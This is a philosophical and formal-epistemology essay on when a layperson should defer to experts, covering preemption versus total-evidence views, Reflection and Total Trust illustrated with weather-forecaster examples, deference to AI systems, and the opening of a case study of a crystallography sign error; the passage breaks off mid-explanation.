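Raz could reply that the expert was never an authority on the 100 questions about the person's own back. This saves the argument by narrowing the expert's domain, but the person then needs to know which questions fall within it. To find out, they would need a record of their own estimates, scored against independent feedback, and someone who has deferred on everything from the start has no such record.

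Lackey suggests policies that she thinks would work better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows, or is certain, that the authority is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople are rarely in a position to know this, and that their certainty often comes from their ignorance of the subject. Both points seem right. Lackey's policies work when certainty goes with accuracy, as in the third row of the table, and fail when it doesn't, as in the fourth.

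Another of Lackey's replies is harder to answer. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on only 75% of trials, so they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Lackey points out that people could match the rats without replacing any reasons, by treating the authority's word as strong enough to always outweigh everything else. The track record would be identical, so it can't show that replacing one's reasons is better than outweighing them.

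### Outrageous claims and corrupt communities

Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient may refuse, because the patient has more trust in the belief that nobody should take so many pills than in the belief that this doctor is a good guide to health. The patient then stops treating the doctor as an authority, so preemption no longer applies.

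Lackey argues that Zagzebski isn't entitled to this answer. Suppose someone regards their pastor as an authority on morality, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. The claim is implausible because of everything else the churchgoer knows about men and women. But once the pastor has spoken, preemption requires the churchgoer to set all of that aside. It isn't clear how the claim could then strike them as outrageous, or how they could rationally reject it. If they may compare the pastor's claims with what they already know, to see whether the pastor still deserves authority, they are weighing evidence after all. Lackey also doubts that telling people to follow an authority "all of the time" is consistent with letting them stop whenever the authority's advice is crazy.

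A similar problem arises when two authorities disagree. If the patient regards both Dr. Lin and Dr. Costa as authorities, each doctor's opinion replaces the patient's other reasons, and the patient seems to have no way to compare the two opinions.

Zagzebski holds that the reasons authorities give us don't combine with ordinary evidence. On Lackey's reading, this means that new evidence against the pastor's claim can't weaken the belief any more than old evidence could. Lackey concludes that beliefs held this way aren't rational, because a rational belief must be open to counterevidence. She adds that someone who eventually drops an authority faces an "epistemic catastrophe", because for years they had no need to collect evidence, listen to opponents or think the question through, and so have little to fall back on.

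Her objection about corrupt communities concerns how people choose authorities. A person who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that believing what the group teaches is the best way to form beliefs that will survive reflection. That judgement may even be correct, because the person reflects using beliefs the group taught them. The more insular the group, the more easily its doctrines survive reflection. Zagzebski's conditions then make it rational to defer to the group's leaders, and by deferring, the person loses the evidence that might have led them to reject the group's teaching.

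Jäger answers that the leaders wouldn't count as authorities if the definition required authorities to be in a much better position to know, not just to seem so. He accepts that this doesn't help with the practical problem, since people would still pick the wrong authorities. A member of the group can't use the definition to tell a real authority from an apparent one.

### Reasons about the question and reasons to doubt the authority

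Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a narrower version of preemption that is meant to survive these objections. Their argument uses undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to stop relying on some evidence but are not evidence for the opposite conclusion. In Grundmann's example in *Preemptive Authority*, Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer go by how they look. Likewise, a patient who learns Dr. Lin's opinion should stop relying on their own weighing of the evidence, because they now know that someone with better judgement has already weighed it.

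Hexsel sets out the view in two clauses. When a layperson learns how confident an authority is in p,

1. the layperson has a reason to adopt the same confidence;
2. the authority's opinion screens off all the layperson's evidence about p that belongs to the authority's domain, unless the layperson has reason to believe that the authority ignored it.

The argument for the second clause starts with an authority who is, say, 86% confident. If the layperson gives their own evidence any weight, they end up at a different figure, perhaps 84% or 88%. But they have reason to think that 86% reflects the evidence better than any figure of their own, so they should consider the new figure less accurate.

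This leaves the layperson free to use evidence from outside the domain. Grundmann mentions what other experts say, logic, the meanings of words, and knowledge from other disciplines. A patient can refuse the 4,000 pills because they would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors wrote them. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, listeners can use physics to object. Agreement among laypeople may also help. If 1,000 people who are each right slightly more than half the time do a sum independently and all get the same answer, Grundmann says, they outweigh one expert who is right 90% of the time.

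Grundmann holds that a claim can sound absurd and still be true. Relativity theory implies that there is no absolute answer to whether two events are simultaneous, which seems obviously wrong to most people. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal that there is no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. About 85% of people keep their first door, although switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Someone who dismissed every expert claim that sounded absurd would reject these two correct claims along with the 4,000 pills.

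Grundmann also concedes that if the patient lives in an isolated community with no word of other doctors, it could be rational to accept the prescription, though he allows that such high stakes might call for a second opinion first. He likewise holds that if the churchgoer has never heard of a moral authority who disagrees with the pastor, the churchgoer should accept what the pastor says about women. He explains that rational beliefs can be false. That may be so, but it does not answer Lackey's point about corrupt communities, which is that the people who most need to detect an authority's error have no permitted means of doing so.

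The reply works only if one can separate reasons about the question from reasons to doubt the authority, which is often impossible. Once a doctor has asserted p, the doctor is right about it if and only if p is true. Evidence against p is therefore evidence that the doctor has made a mistake this time, and it may also show that the doctor's judgement is flawed more generally.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the patient starts out 99% sure that the doctor's judgement about doses is sound. A doctor of sound judgement might prescribe 4,000 pills an hour once in a million consultations, and one who is confused or joking might do so once in a thousand. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that the doctor's judgement is sound fall from 99 to 1 to

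99 × (1/1,000,000) / (1/1,000) = 0.099 to 1,

which is a probability of about 9%. The patient has stopped trusting the doctor, for a good reason. But the figure of one in a million came from the patient's own idea of a sensible dose, and that is partly a belief about medicine.

Grundmann says that Fred can't treat the vividness of the red as a sign that his colleague lied about the lighting, because that evidence now has no weight. The comparison seems to me to fail here, and the report should not rely on it.

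A white widget looks red under red light, so Fred should expect it to look red if his colleague is telling the truth. But no one should expect a doctor of sound judgement to prescribe 4,000 pills an hour, so that prescription counts against the doctor.

The line between the two sorts of reasons also blurs when laypeople can observe the results themselves. Jäger discusses a case in which an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say that the layperson may rely on this observation, because looking is as good a method as any the astronomer has, so the question no longer falls within the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority over the question even when the layperson does see the comet. This result is less odd if the domain covers only predicting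 the comet, not seeing it. But then the layperson detects the error through independent feedback about a question they never deferred on.

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises a further objection to the modified versions of preemption. Hexsel recounts one of her examples, an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted patients over some thirty years under cover of his expertise. If such a doctor says that a procedure is standard practice, preemption seems to require the patient to believe him. Hexsel replies that the view applies only when the patient has good reason to think that the doctor believes what he says, and that a patient whom he has begun to assault has plenty of reason to think he is lying. This reply protects the patient only by letting her use her own judgement that what is happening isn't medicine, which is the question on which he claimed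 authority.

Constantin and Grundmann are right that a layperson shouldn't count again what an expert has already weighed properly. A better dividing line than theirs would separate that evidence from evidence the expert has missed or misjudged. Their second clause covers evidence that the layperson has reason to suspect the expert missed, but not evidence that the expert saw and misjudged, like the misread rash. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises qualified versions of preemption on related grounds, arguing that some can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority.

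### Weighing the authority's word with other evidence

Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers. On the total evidence view, an expert's word is a strong reason that one weighs together with all one's others. Her model is a jury, which hears experts from both sides and then reaches its own verdict. The churchgoer can reject the pastor's claim because a lifetime of evidence about women outweighs it. Advisers also have to explain themselves, so Lackey thinks laypeople can judge them partly by how well they clarify a question and respond to concerns. (A clear and patient adviser can still be wrong, as Goldman's warning about well-coached witnesses suggests.)

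The view's main risk is double counting. Suppose a blood test favours a diagnosis by 4 to 1, and the rest of the patient's file independently favours it by 3 to 1. Starting from even odds, a doctor who has seen both should arrive at 12 to 1, or 92%. If the patient has also seen the test result and multiplies the doctor's odds by 4, the patient gets 48 to 1, or 98%, which is too confident. But if the doctor never saw the test, the doctor's odds are only 3 to 1, and multiplying by 4 gives the correct 12 to 1. Whether the patient's adjustment is a mistake therefore depends on whether the doctor had seen the test.

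Jäger doubts that the charge of double counting is clear. If I believe p because of a reason r, and an authority believes p partly because of r, then the fact that the authority relied on r is a different reason from r, so perhaps I can use both. The two reasons do differ, but that doesn't settle whether counting both adds support. If the authority weighed r correctly, r gives me no further support for p once I know the authority's opinion.

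However, authorities don't always know what the layperson knows. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should take another route, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed. He couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons and rejected them or had never thought of them, and the right response depended on which it was.

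### Settling the dispute by expected accuracy

Bokros (2021), whose model both Jäger and Lange cite, asks which policy would make a person's beliefs most accurate. The model measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's confidence in a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is 80% confident in a claim gets a penalty of 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Bokros defines an authority on a claim as someone whose expected accuracy about it I judge to be higher than mine would be without them.

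Given that definition, Raz's argument is strong. If the authority's confidence in p is x, complete deference means adopting x, and any other figure will usually have a worse expected score. In response to Lackey's exceptions, Bokros argues that anyone who could reliably spot the authority's mistakes about a claim would be the better judge of it, so the supposed authority wouldn't be an authority on that claim. This is true, but it follows from defining authority claim by claim. A patient who knows only that Dr. Lin is good at medicine in general doesn't know on which claims Dr. Lin is an authority in this sense.

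Bokros accepts one exception, in which an amateur detective finds a clue that the chief inspector hasn't seen. The detective would do best to believe what the inspector would believe after learning of the clue. That requires knowing how the inspector would interpret it, which someone who sees only the inspector's conclusion usually can't work out. The client likewise couldn't tell how Anna's estimate should change when her supplier went bankrupt.

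In the example of 1,000 questions, this exception lowers the average penalty slightly when one's own estimate is independent. Someone who is 95% confident in each of the expert's answers gets an average penalty of 0.0475. But the expert is right on 665 of the 680 questions where the two agree and on 285 of the 320 where they disagree, so someone who is 98% confident after agreement and 89% confident after disagreement gets an average penalty of about 0.0458. That person still accepts the expert's answer to every question. If the expert had already used everything behind the person's estimate, there would be no gain.

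In the case of the 4,000 pills, Bokros reads the requirement to defer as a conditional: if you judge that someone is an authority on p, defer to them on p. You can satisfy it either by deferring or by withdrawing the judgement that they are an authority. Suppose the patient is 99% sure that the doctor is the better judge and 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should then withdraw the judgement about the doctor, because it is the less certain of the two.

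People are rarely certain that someone else is the better judge. Bokros therefore recommends an average:

new confidence in p = w × (authority's confidence) + (1 − w) × (own confidence),

where w is the probability that the other person really is the better judge. With w at 95%, a specialist at 90% and a patient at 20%, the patient should move to 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 86.5%. Only when w is exactly 1 does the patient's own view drop out. Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is right in nearly all real cases and that preemption is right only given complete certainty, although in practice the two often give almost the same answer.

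The formula can't detect errors by itself. If the patient sets w at 99% and a doctor is certain that the patient should take the 4,000 pills, the formula makes the patient about 99% confident that they should. To avoid that result, the patient has to lower w first, and Bokros leaves the question of when to do so to a separate account of how people identify authorities. The model therefore specifies how much to defer once one has judged the expert, but not how someone who can't assess the expert's claims should make or revise that judgement.

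### Deference to AI systems

Lange applies the same dispute to artificial intelligence. Some systems are more reliable than human experts within a narrow field, and Lange considers the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. He rejects it, because he thinks that the standard objections to preemption are stronger for machines than for people:

- A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account when it hasn't.
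- Automated systems can shape what people see and read, often invisibly, which makes a corrupt environment harder to recognise. Lange adds that such systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt, which can give away a human expert who is out of their depth.
- Many systems return a verdict without reasons, so a user who gives up their own reasons gets none in exchange.

The last two points apply more to a program that labels images than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and explain its answers. But a user who can't assess claims in the domain can't assess the explanation either, and may find a fluent one reassuring.

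Lange proposes that users defer by default to systems that have proved reliable, but withhold or revisit deference under any of four conditions:

1. **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. **Reliability undermining:** evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees.
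4. **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange calls this a total evidence view. In practice it is close to Constantin and Grundmann's position, because the user follows the system unless one of the listed exceptions applies.

Suppose someone with no medical training photographs a spot on the skin, and an app classifies it as a harmless mole. The user might learn from the app's documentation that its makers tested it only on adults, and stop using it on a child. But if they tested it only on moles and the spot is something else, the user would need a dermatologist to recognise the mismatch.

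Recurring errors are even harder for one person to see. An app that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of making no mistakes in ten uses, and the user may not find out for years whether a "harmless" verdict was correct. Evidence of bias has to come from people who compare many verdicts with biopsies.

Disagreement is easier to notice. If a dermatologist says that the mole looks suspicious, the user can see that this conflicts with the app's verdict without knowing any medicine. But the user has to ask for a second opinion, and needs some reason to think that the dermatologist is about as reliable as the app. A second app may share the first one's mistakes if it was trained on the same images, so it may not disagree when the first is wrong.

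The user is best placed to notice missing evidence. They know that the mole bled last week and that the app saw only a photograph. They may not know whether bleeding matters, but they can ask a doctor. This works only if the user keeps paying attention to the mole after the app has called it harmless.

Lange acknowledges that few current systems meet the standard for deference, which includes giving users the means to detect when one of the four conditions holds. A user without medical knowledge relies almost entirely on others to provide the means to detect domain mismatch and recurring errors.

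## A weather forecaster whose probabilities one adopts

A patient who has judged how good a doctor is can use Bokros's weighted average to work out how far to move towards the doctor's opinion. Formal epistemologists have also asked what it would take to defer completely to someone's probabilities. They often use the example of a weather forecaster, because forecasters state their confidence as a number and people soon find out what the weather was.

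### The Reflection principle

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes deferring completely to his local weather forecaster. His probability of rain, given that hers is 60%, is also 60%, and he treats her other opinions about the weather the same way. He defers to her information because he assumes that she has all his relevant information and more. He also defers to her judgement, meaning the way she draws conclusions from that information.

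To put this in symbols, let π stand for your probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities that the expert might have. The Reflection principle is then

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A), for every proposition A.

In words: given that the expert's probabilities are such and such, have those. (The name comes from a principle about one's own future opinions. If you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain a 25% chance, then on that supposition you should give it 25% today.)

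Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, illustrates the appeal of such a rule with a weather app that shows a 30% chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. To treat this like any other evidence, a user would have to estimate how likely the app was to show exactly 30% if a hurricane were coming, and how likely if not. Few Londoners have an opinion about either. Adopting the 30% is much easier, and probably gives them a better estimate than they could work out from their own ideas about hurricanes.

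Under Reflection, your own earlier estimate makes no difference. If one listener thought that rain had a 20% chance and another thought 70%, both move to 60% when the forecaster gives that figure. The rule also settles how they should respond to any further evidence F. Since π(A and F | P = ρ) = ρ(A and F), and π(F | P = ρ) = ρ(F), dividing one by the other gives

π(A | P = ρ and F) = ρ(A | F).

You therefore end up with the opinion the forecaster would have if she learned F. If she already knows F, then ρ(F) = 1 and the right-hand side is just ρ(A), so her forecast screens off F completely. Gallow's definition of deference in *Local and Global Deference* requires this. Your probability for A should equal the expert's even given any "admissible" evidence, meaning evidence that leaves you with reason to keep deferring. Gallow thinks the expert's own evidence will usually be admissible.

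Suppose the forecaster misreads a falling barometer as a sign of fine weather and gives rain only a 10% chance. Your barometer is falling too. She has already seen the pressure readings, so under Reflection yours adds nothing and you stay at 10%. If she hadn't seen them, you could use yours, but only as she would, as a sign of fine weather. Evidence she lacks can therefore make up for her ignorance but not for her bad judgement. When she has all your evidence, as in Elga's example, you can never use it to detect her errors.

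Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. A drunk forecaster may have excellent information and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. If a forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, Elga would decide that she was crazy, as he would the doctor in the case of the 4,000 pills.

He also considers a forecaster of sound judgement who, like Bokros's chief inspector, lacks a fact. She gives rain a 5% chance, but he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would give rain if she knew this, which he writes as P′(H | X), where P′ is her set of probabilities, H is rain and X is his extra information.

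### Experts who aren't sure they are the expert

Reflection has a further problem even when nobody is drunk or badly informed. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert "modest" if the expert is less than certain of being the expert. Its simplest example has two possibilities, a and b. The expert is 70% confident of a if a is true, but only 40% confident of a if b is true.

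In a weather version of this example, a is a wet week and b is a dry one. Rosa's forecasting methods suit wet weeks and Tom's suit dry ones, so Rosa is the expert on this week's weather if the week will be wet, and Tom is if it will be dry. Rosa gives a wet week a 70% chance and Tom gives it 40%. They know each other's forecasts, but neither knows which of them is the expert, because that depends on the weather.

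Suppose you now learn that the expert, whoever it is, gives a wet week a 70% chance. Only Rosa gives that figure, so you should be certain that she is the expert and that the week will be wet. But under Reflection you should be only 70% confident of a wet week, so you can't follow the rule without contradicting yourself.

The same thing happens with any modest expert. If ρ is a modest set of probabilities, then ρ(P = ρ) is less than 1, because the expert has some doubt about being the expert. But π(P = ρ | P = ρ) is 1, because it is the probability of something given itself. Reflection requires the two to be equal, so nobody who thinks the expert might be modest can satisfy it.

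Yet deferring is a good idea here. The expert gives 70% to a wet week if it will be wet and 60% to a dry week if it will be dry, so someone who starts at 50% would get closer to the truth in either case by adopting the expert's figure.

Reflection fails because Rosa formed her opinion without knowing that she was the expert. You have learned something that she didn't know, just as Elga knew about the cloud seeding. The usual repair, called New Reflection, has the same form as Elga's answer in that case:

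π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ).

Given that the expert has certain probabilities, you adopt the ones the expert would have after learning that those probabilities are the expert's. If Rosa learned that she was the expert, she would become certain of a wet week. You should therefore be certain of one too, which removes the contradiction.

### Deferring to someone who is always wrong

With the forecasts changed, Rosa gives a wet week a 20% chance and Tom gives it 80%. The expert is still Rosa if the week will be wet and Tom if it will be dry, so the expert gives the wrong answer an 80% chance whatever the weather.

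Someone who starts at 50% and knows all this still satisfies New Reflection. If the expert's probabilities are Rosa's, the week will be wet, so this person should become certain of a wet week on learning that they are Rosa's. Rosa would be certain too if she learned that she was the expert. The same holds for Tom and a dry week. New Reflection constrains the opinions that experts would have after learning that they are experts, but it barely constrains the opinions they actually have, which are the ones a listener hears.

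Suppose you can stake $1 at even odds on a wet week or a dry one, and you let the expert choose for you. With these forecasts, Rosa bets on a dry week when it will be wet, and Tom bets on a wet week when it will be dry, so you are certain to lose $1. If you always bet on a wet week yourself, you break even on average. With the original forecasts of 70% and 40%, the expert wins you $1 whatever the weather.

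Dorst and colleagues accept that the example is artificial and that, for some kinds of expert, there may be general reasons it couldn't arise. But it could arise with a fool. A rule under which someone counts as deferring to a source they know to be wrong leaves out an important part of deference.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their proposal, you defer to an expert if you would always be willing to give the expert power of attorney, whatever the decision. More exactly, the result that you expect from letting the expert choose must be at least as good as the result you expect from any option you could pick yourself. (The expert chooses using your preferences, so the only question is whose probabilities to use.)

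They show that this is equivalent to a condition on opinions, which they call Total Trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the number of millimetres of rain tomorrow or the payout of a bet. Write E_π(X) for your estimate of X and E(X) for the expert's. You totally trust the expert if

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

If all you learn is that the expert's estimate is at least 10 mm, yours should be at least 10 mm too. Likewise, if all you learn is that the expert's estimate is at most 2 mm, yours should be at most 2 mm.

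An example in Dorst's *Evidence* shows why Total Trust, which uses thresholds, can hold when Reflection, which uses exact probabilities, fails. Either you or Imani is the expert. Imani is certain that she is, and you think each of you has a 50% chance. If you learn that the expert gives Imani exactly a 50% chance of being the expert, the expert must be you, so your probability for Imani falls to zero and Reflection fails. If you learn that the expert gives her at least a 50% chance, you learn nothing new, since you both do, and you stay at 50%, as Total Trust allows.

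Anyone who would hand over every decision to a forecaster must satisfy Total Trust. Suppose she estimates rainfall in whole millimetres, and whenever she expects 10 mm or more, you expect only 7 mm. Someone offers you a choice between $1 for each millimetre that falls and a fixed $9.50. If the forecaster decides for you, she takes the rainfall money whenever she expects 10 mm or more, and on those days you expect only $7. By your own estimate, you would do better to take the $9.50 every time. So if you violate Total Trust, there is a decision you wouldn't hand over. Dorst and colleagues also prove the converse, which is harder to prove.

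Trusting the expert about every individual proposition isn't enough. In another of their examples, adapted here to weather, you give a storm 17%, cloud 56% and sunshine 27%. A bet wins $29 in a storm, but loses $3 if it is cloudy and $13 if it is sunny. By your probabilities, its expected value is 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −$0.26. The expert might have any of three sets of probabilities, under which the bet is worth an average of $6.90, $0.30 and $0.60. The expert is therefore certain to take the bet, but you would decline it. Yet your probabilities meet the threshold condition for every proposition, even given any other proposition. They fail it only for quantities such as the value of this bet.

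Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable in this sense, or "strictly proper", if people always expect their own estimate to score better than any other particular number they could give. A measure without that property would reward people for misreporting their estimates.

The Brier score, which Bokros used, is strictly proper, but a good expected Brier score isn't enough on its own. Dorst and colleagues credit the philosopher Richard Pettigrew with an example of this, adapted here to rain. Suppose you think rain has a 20% chance, and you know the forecaster will give it 100% if it is coming and 40% if it isn't. Her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, and yours is 0.16. But she would always accept a bet that wins $7 if it rains and loses $3 if it doesn't, because even at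 40% she values it at 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = $1. You expect to lose $1 on it. Her forecasts must therefore have a worse expected score than yours on some other strictly proper measure.

Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, proves the link with accuracy more directly, using a measure due to Jason Konek that scores opinions by how well they guide choices about gambles. Opinions are less accurate the more they make losing gambles look acceptable or winning ones look unacceptable, with each mistake weighted by the amount at stake.

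### Deferring on some questions only

Almost nobody should be trusted on everything, although the discussion so far has assumed such an expert. A person might let a forecaster decide whether to take an umbrella, but not, in an example from Dorst and colleagues, whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

They therefore define trust relative to a question. You totally trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather if you satisfy the threshold condition for every quantity whose value depends only on tomorrow's weather. Handing over decisions about tomorrow's weather means letting her make any decision whose results depend only on tomorrow's weather. They prove that trusting an expert's estimates of a quantity is equivalent to expecting those estimates to be at least as accurate as yours. They conjecture that trust and handing over decisions remain equivalent when limited to a question, but prove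 only that handing over the decisions implies trust.

The boundary isn't always clear. Elga notes, crediting Rich Thomason, that there is no limit to the kinds of evidence that might bear on the weather. If you defer to a forecaster on every claim about rain, you may also be deferring to her on how to interpret a physics experiment or an economic report, because either might turn out to be relevant to rain.

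If an expert has no doubt about being the expert, and you totally trust that expert on every question, you have to match the expert's probabilities exactly, as Reflection requires. You may not have to match them if you totally trust the same expert on only one question, so limiting deference in this way makes room for correction.

### Alice's forecasts

*Local Trust*, a post in *Deference and Delegation*, a 2025 series on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates this with a forecaster named Alice. She gives rain a chance of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. You know how often she gives each figure and how often it then rains. Over 300 typical days, the figures work out like this:

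| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Days on which it rains | Your probability after hearing hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 0% | 60 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 120 of the 300 days, so before hearing from Alice you give rain a 40% chance. When she says 75%, you lower that to 70% because you know she is slightly overconfident at that level.

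You still totally trust her about rain, because the frequency of rain is on the correct side of every threshold. She gives at least 75% on 120 days, and it rains on 90 of them, exactly 75%. She gives at least 25% on 240 days, and it rains on half of them. She gives at most 25% on 180 days, and it rains on 30 of them, about 17%.

You would therefore let her handle any bet on rain rather than decide before hearing her forecast. A bet that wins $27 if it rains and loses $73 if it doesn't is worth taking only if rain is more than 73% likely. With your own probability of rain at 40%, you would decline it every day and make nothing. Alice accepts it whenever she says 75% or 100%. On the 20 days when she is certain, she wins 20 × 27 = $540. On the 100 days when she says 75%, it rains on 70, so she wins 70 × 27 = $1,890 and loses 30 × 73 = $2,190. Over the 300 days she is $240 ahead, or $0.80 a day.

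If you can hear her forecast first and then decide, you do better still. At 70% you decline the bet, so you accept it only when she is certain, and you win $540, or $1.80 a day. Brier scores give the same ranking, although the two policies that use her forecasts are very close:

| Whose probabilities decide | Average gain per day on this bet | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yours, before hearing Alice | $0 | 0.240 |
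| Alice's | $0.80 | 0.146 |
| Yours, after hearing Alice | $1.80 | 0.145 |

Your correction changes the decision only for bets that break even somewhere between 70% and 75%. At even odds, for instance, you and Alice would accept on the same days. But if Alice were any more overconfident at 75%, she would lose your total trust. Suppose it rained on 65 of those 100 days instead of 70. On a bet that wins $26 or loses $74, she would lose money overall, because her gains on the 20 days when she was certain of rain would no longer cover her losses on the 100 days. You would then rather decline that bet yourself than let her decide.

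One reader asked whether the example makes you more of an expert on Alice's calibration than Alice is. The reply was yes, because Alice is an expert on rain but not necessarily on the quality of her own opinions. The reply also included a more extreme case, in which you start with a 50% probability of rain and Alice will say either 60% or 40%. You know that it will certainly rain if she says 60% and certainly won't if she says 40%. You would rather bet using her probabilities than your 50%, even though you think she is far too cautious.

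Your deference to Alice is limited when a bet depends on her forecast as well as on the weather. Suppose a bet wins $27 if Alice says 75% and it rains, loses $73 if she says 75% and it stays dry, and is void if she gives any other forecast. When she says 75%, Alice values the bet at 0.75 × 27 − 0.25 × 73 = $2 and accepts. You put the chance of rain on those days at 70%, so you value it at 0.70 × 27 − 0.30 × 73 = −$3. So you would let Alice decide every bet on rain alone, but not this one, which is partly a bet on how good her forecasts are.

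So people can hand decisions to an expert without giving up information that corrects her. Someone who totally trusts Alice about rain can let her place every ordinary bet for them and still know that the chance of rain is 70% when she says 75%. If they reflected Alice instead, they would believe 75% and have no correction to make.

### Learning from outcomes

The example assumes the 70% is known. In real life, you would have to learn it, most obviously by recording Alice's forecasts and the actual weather. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The rain is independent feedback, so these records are enough to check calibration.

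Roussos argues that deferring to an expert who isn't perfectly calibrated amounts to treating them as if they were. This can be reasonable while you don't know which way the expert errs, because their probability may still be much better than your own. You may eventually learn the direction from the notebook.

This can take a long time. If it rains on a proportion p of the days in question, and the days are independent of one another, the usual 95% margin of error after n forecasts is about

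1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.70, the margin narrows to five percentage points when n is about 320. Alice says 75% on only a third of days, so collecting that many forecasts takes about 970 days, more than two and a half years. Even then, the range has only about an even chance of excluding 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting her overconfidence, you would need about 610 such forecasts, or five years of daily records. Weather comes in spells, so neighbouring days aren't independent and the true numbers are probably higher.

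Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If it rained on only half the days when Alice said 75%, you would expect about 15 wet days in the first 30 such forecasts. The 25-point gap would exceed the 18-point margin of error, so you could rule out 75% after about three months. If she says 100% and it stays dry, that one day is enough to show that her forecast was wrong.

You can use a calibration record to adjust a type of forecast, but not to identify which particular forecasts were mistaken. A forecaster who knows very little can also be well calibrated. Someone who said 40% every day would be perfectly calibrated in Alice's town, but those forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

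The record also can't help someone who has decided to adopt Alice's probabilities whatever it shows. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities are consistent and who updates them by the standard rule, expects to be well calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that a bad record may therefore change such a person's predictions, but can't persuade them to change their method of prediction. Someone committed to adopting Alice's probabilities is in the same position with respect to her. If she forecast a 75% chance of rain on 1,000 days and only 600 were wet, they would have to attribute the shortfall to luck, even though it is about eleven standard deviations. *The calibration question* says that forecasters may reasonably blame some bad results on luck, but must weigh this against the possibility that they don't know enough.

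Daily weather forecasts are among the easiest expert predictions to check, because everyone can see the outcome within a day. A surgeon who gives an operation a 75% chance of success twice a month would take more than thirteen years to make 320 such forecasts. Someone would also have to follow up every patient, and the surgeon's technique would probably have changed by then.

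## A sign error in a trusted program, 2001 to 2006

Biologists can't check a protein's shape just by looking at it, so they work it out through a long chain of measurement and calculation, and people who use the result usually defer to whoever did the work. Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in San Diego trusted a laboratory program that had changed a sign in the data. As a result, the group published five papers with wrong protein structures between 2001 and 2005, and many other researchers trusted the group.

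The first paper, published in *Science* in 2001, described the structure of MsbA, a protein from the bacterium *E. coli*. MsbA belongs to the ABC transporters, a large family of proteins that move substances across cell membranes. Some pump antibiotics out of bacteria, and others pump chemotherapy drugs out of cancer cells. Miller's 2006 news report for *Science*, *A Scientist's Nightmare* (reposted by Urederra in the forum thread *An honest mistake*), calls Chang's structure the first portrait of an entire ABC transporter. The group later published structures of MsbA from two other bacteria, in 2003 and 2005, and two papers on an unrelated transporter, EmrE, in 2004 and 2005.

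### What the sign does

To find a protein's structure, crystallographers grow a crystal of it and fire X-rays at the crystal, which scatters them into many separate beams called reflections. Each reflection is a wave, with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Adding up the waves gives a map of the electrons in the crystal, and crystallographers then build a model of the protein to fit the map. Apart from a constant factor, the density of electrons at a point r is

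ρ(r) = Σ |F(h)| cos(φ(h) − 2πh·r),

where h labels a reflection, |F(h)| is its amplitude and φ(h) is its phase. A detector records the amplitudes but not the phases.

One way to recover the phases is to soak heavy atoms, such as osmium, into the crystal. Every reflection has a partner, which the crystal produces when the X-rays hit it from the opposite side. The two are normally equally strong, but heavy atoms make them slightly unequal. Wang, Wlodawer and Dauter (2007), in *What happens when the signs of anomalous differences or the handedness…*, give the approximate size of the difference:

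|F(h)| − |F(−h)| ≈ 2F″ sin(φ − φ_A).

Here F″ is the part of the heavy atoms' scattering that causes the inequality, and φ_A is the phase the heavy atoms alone would give. Crystallographers can calculate both once they have located the heavy atoms.

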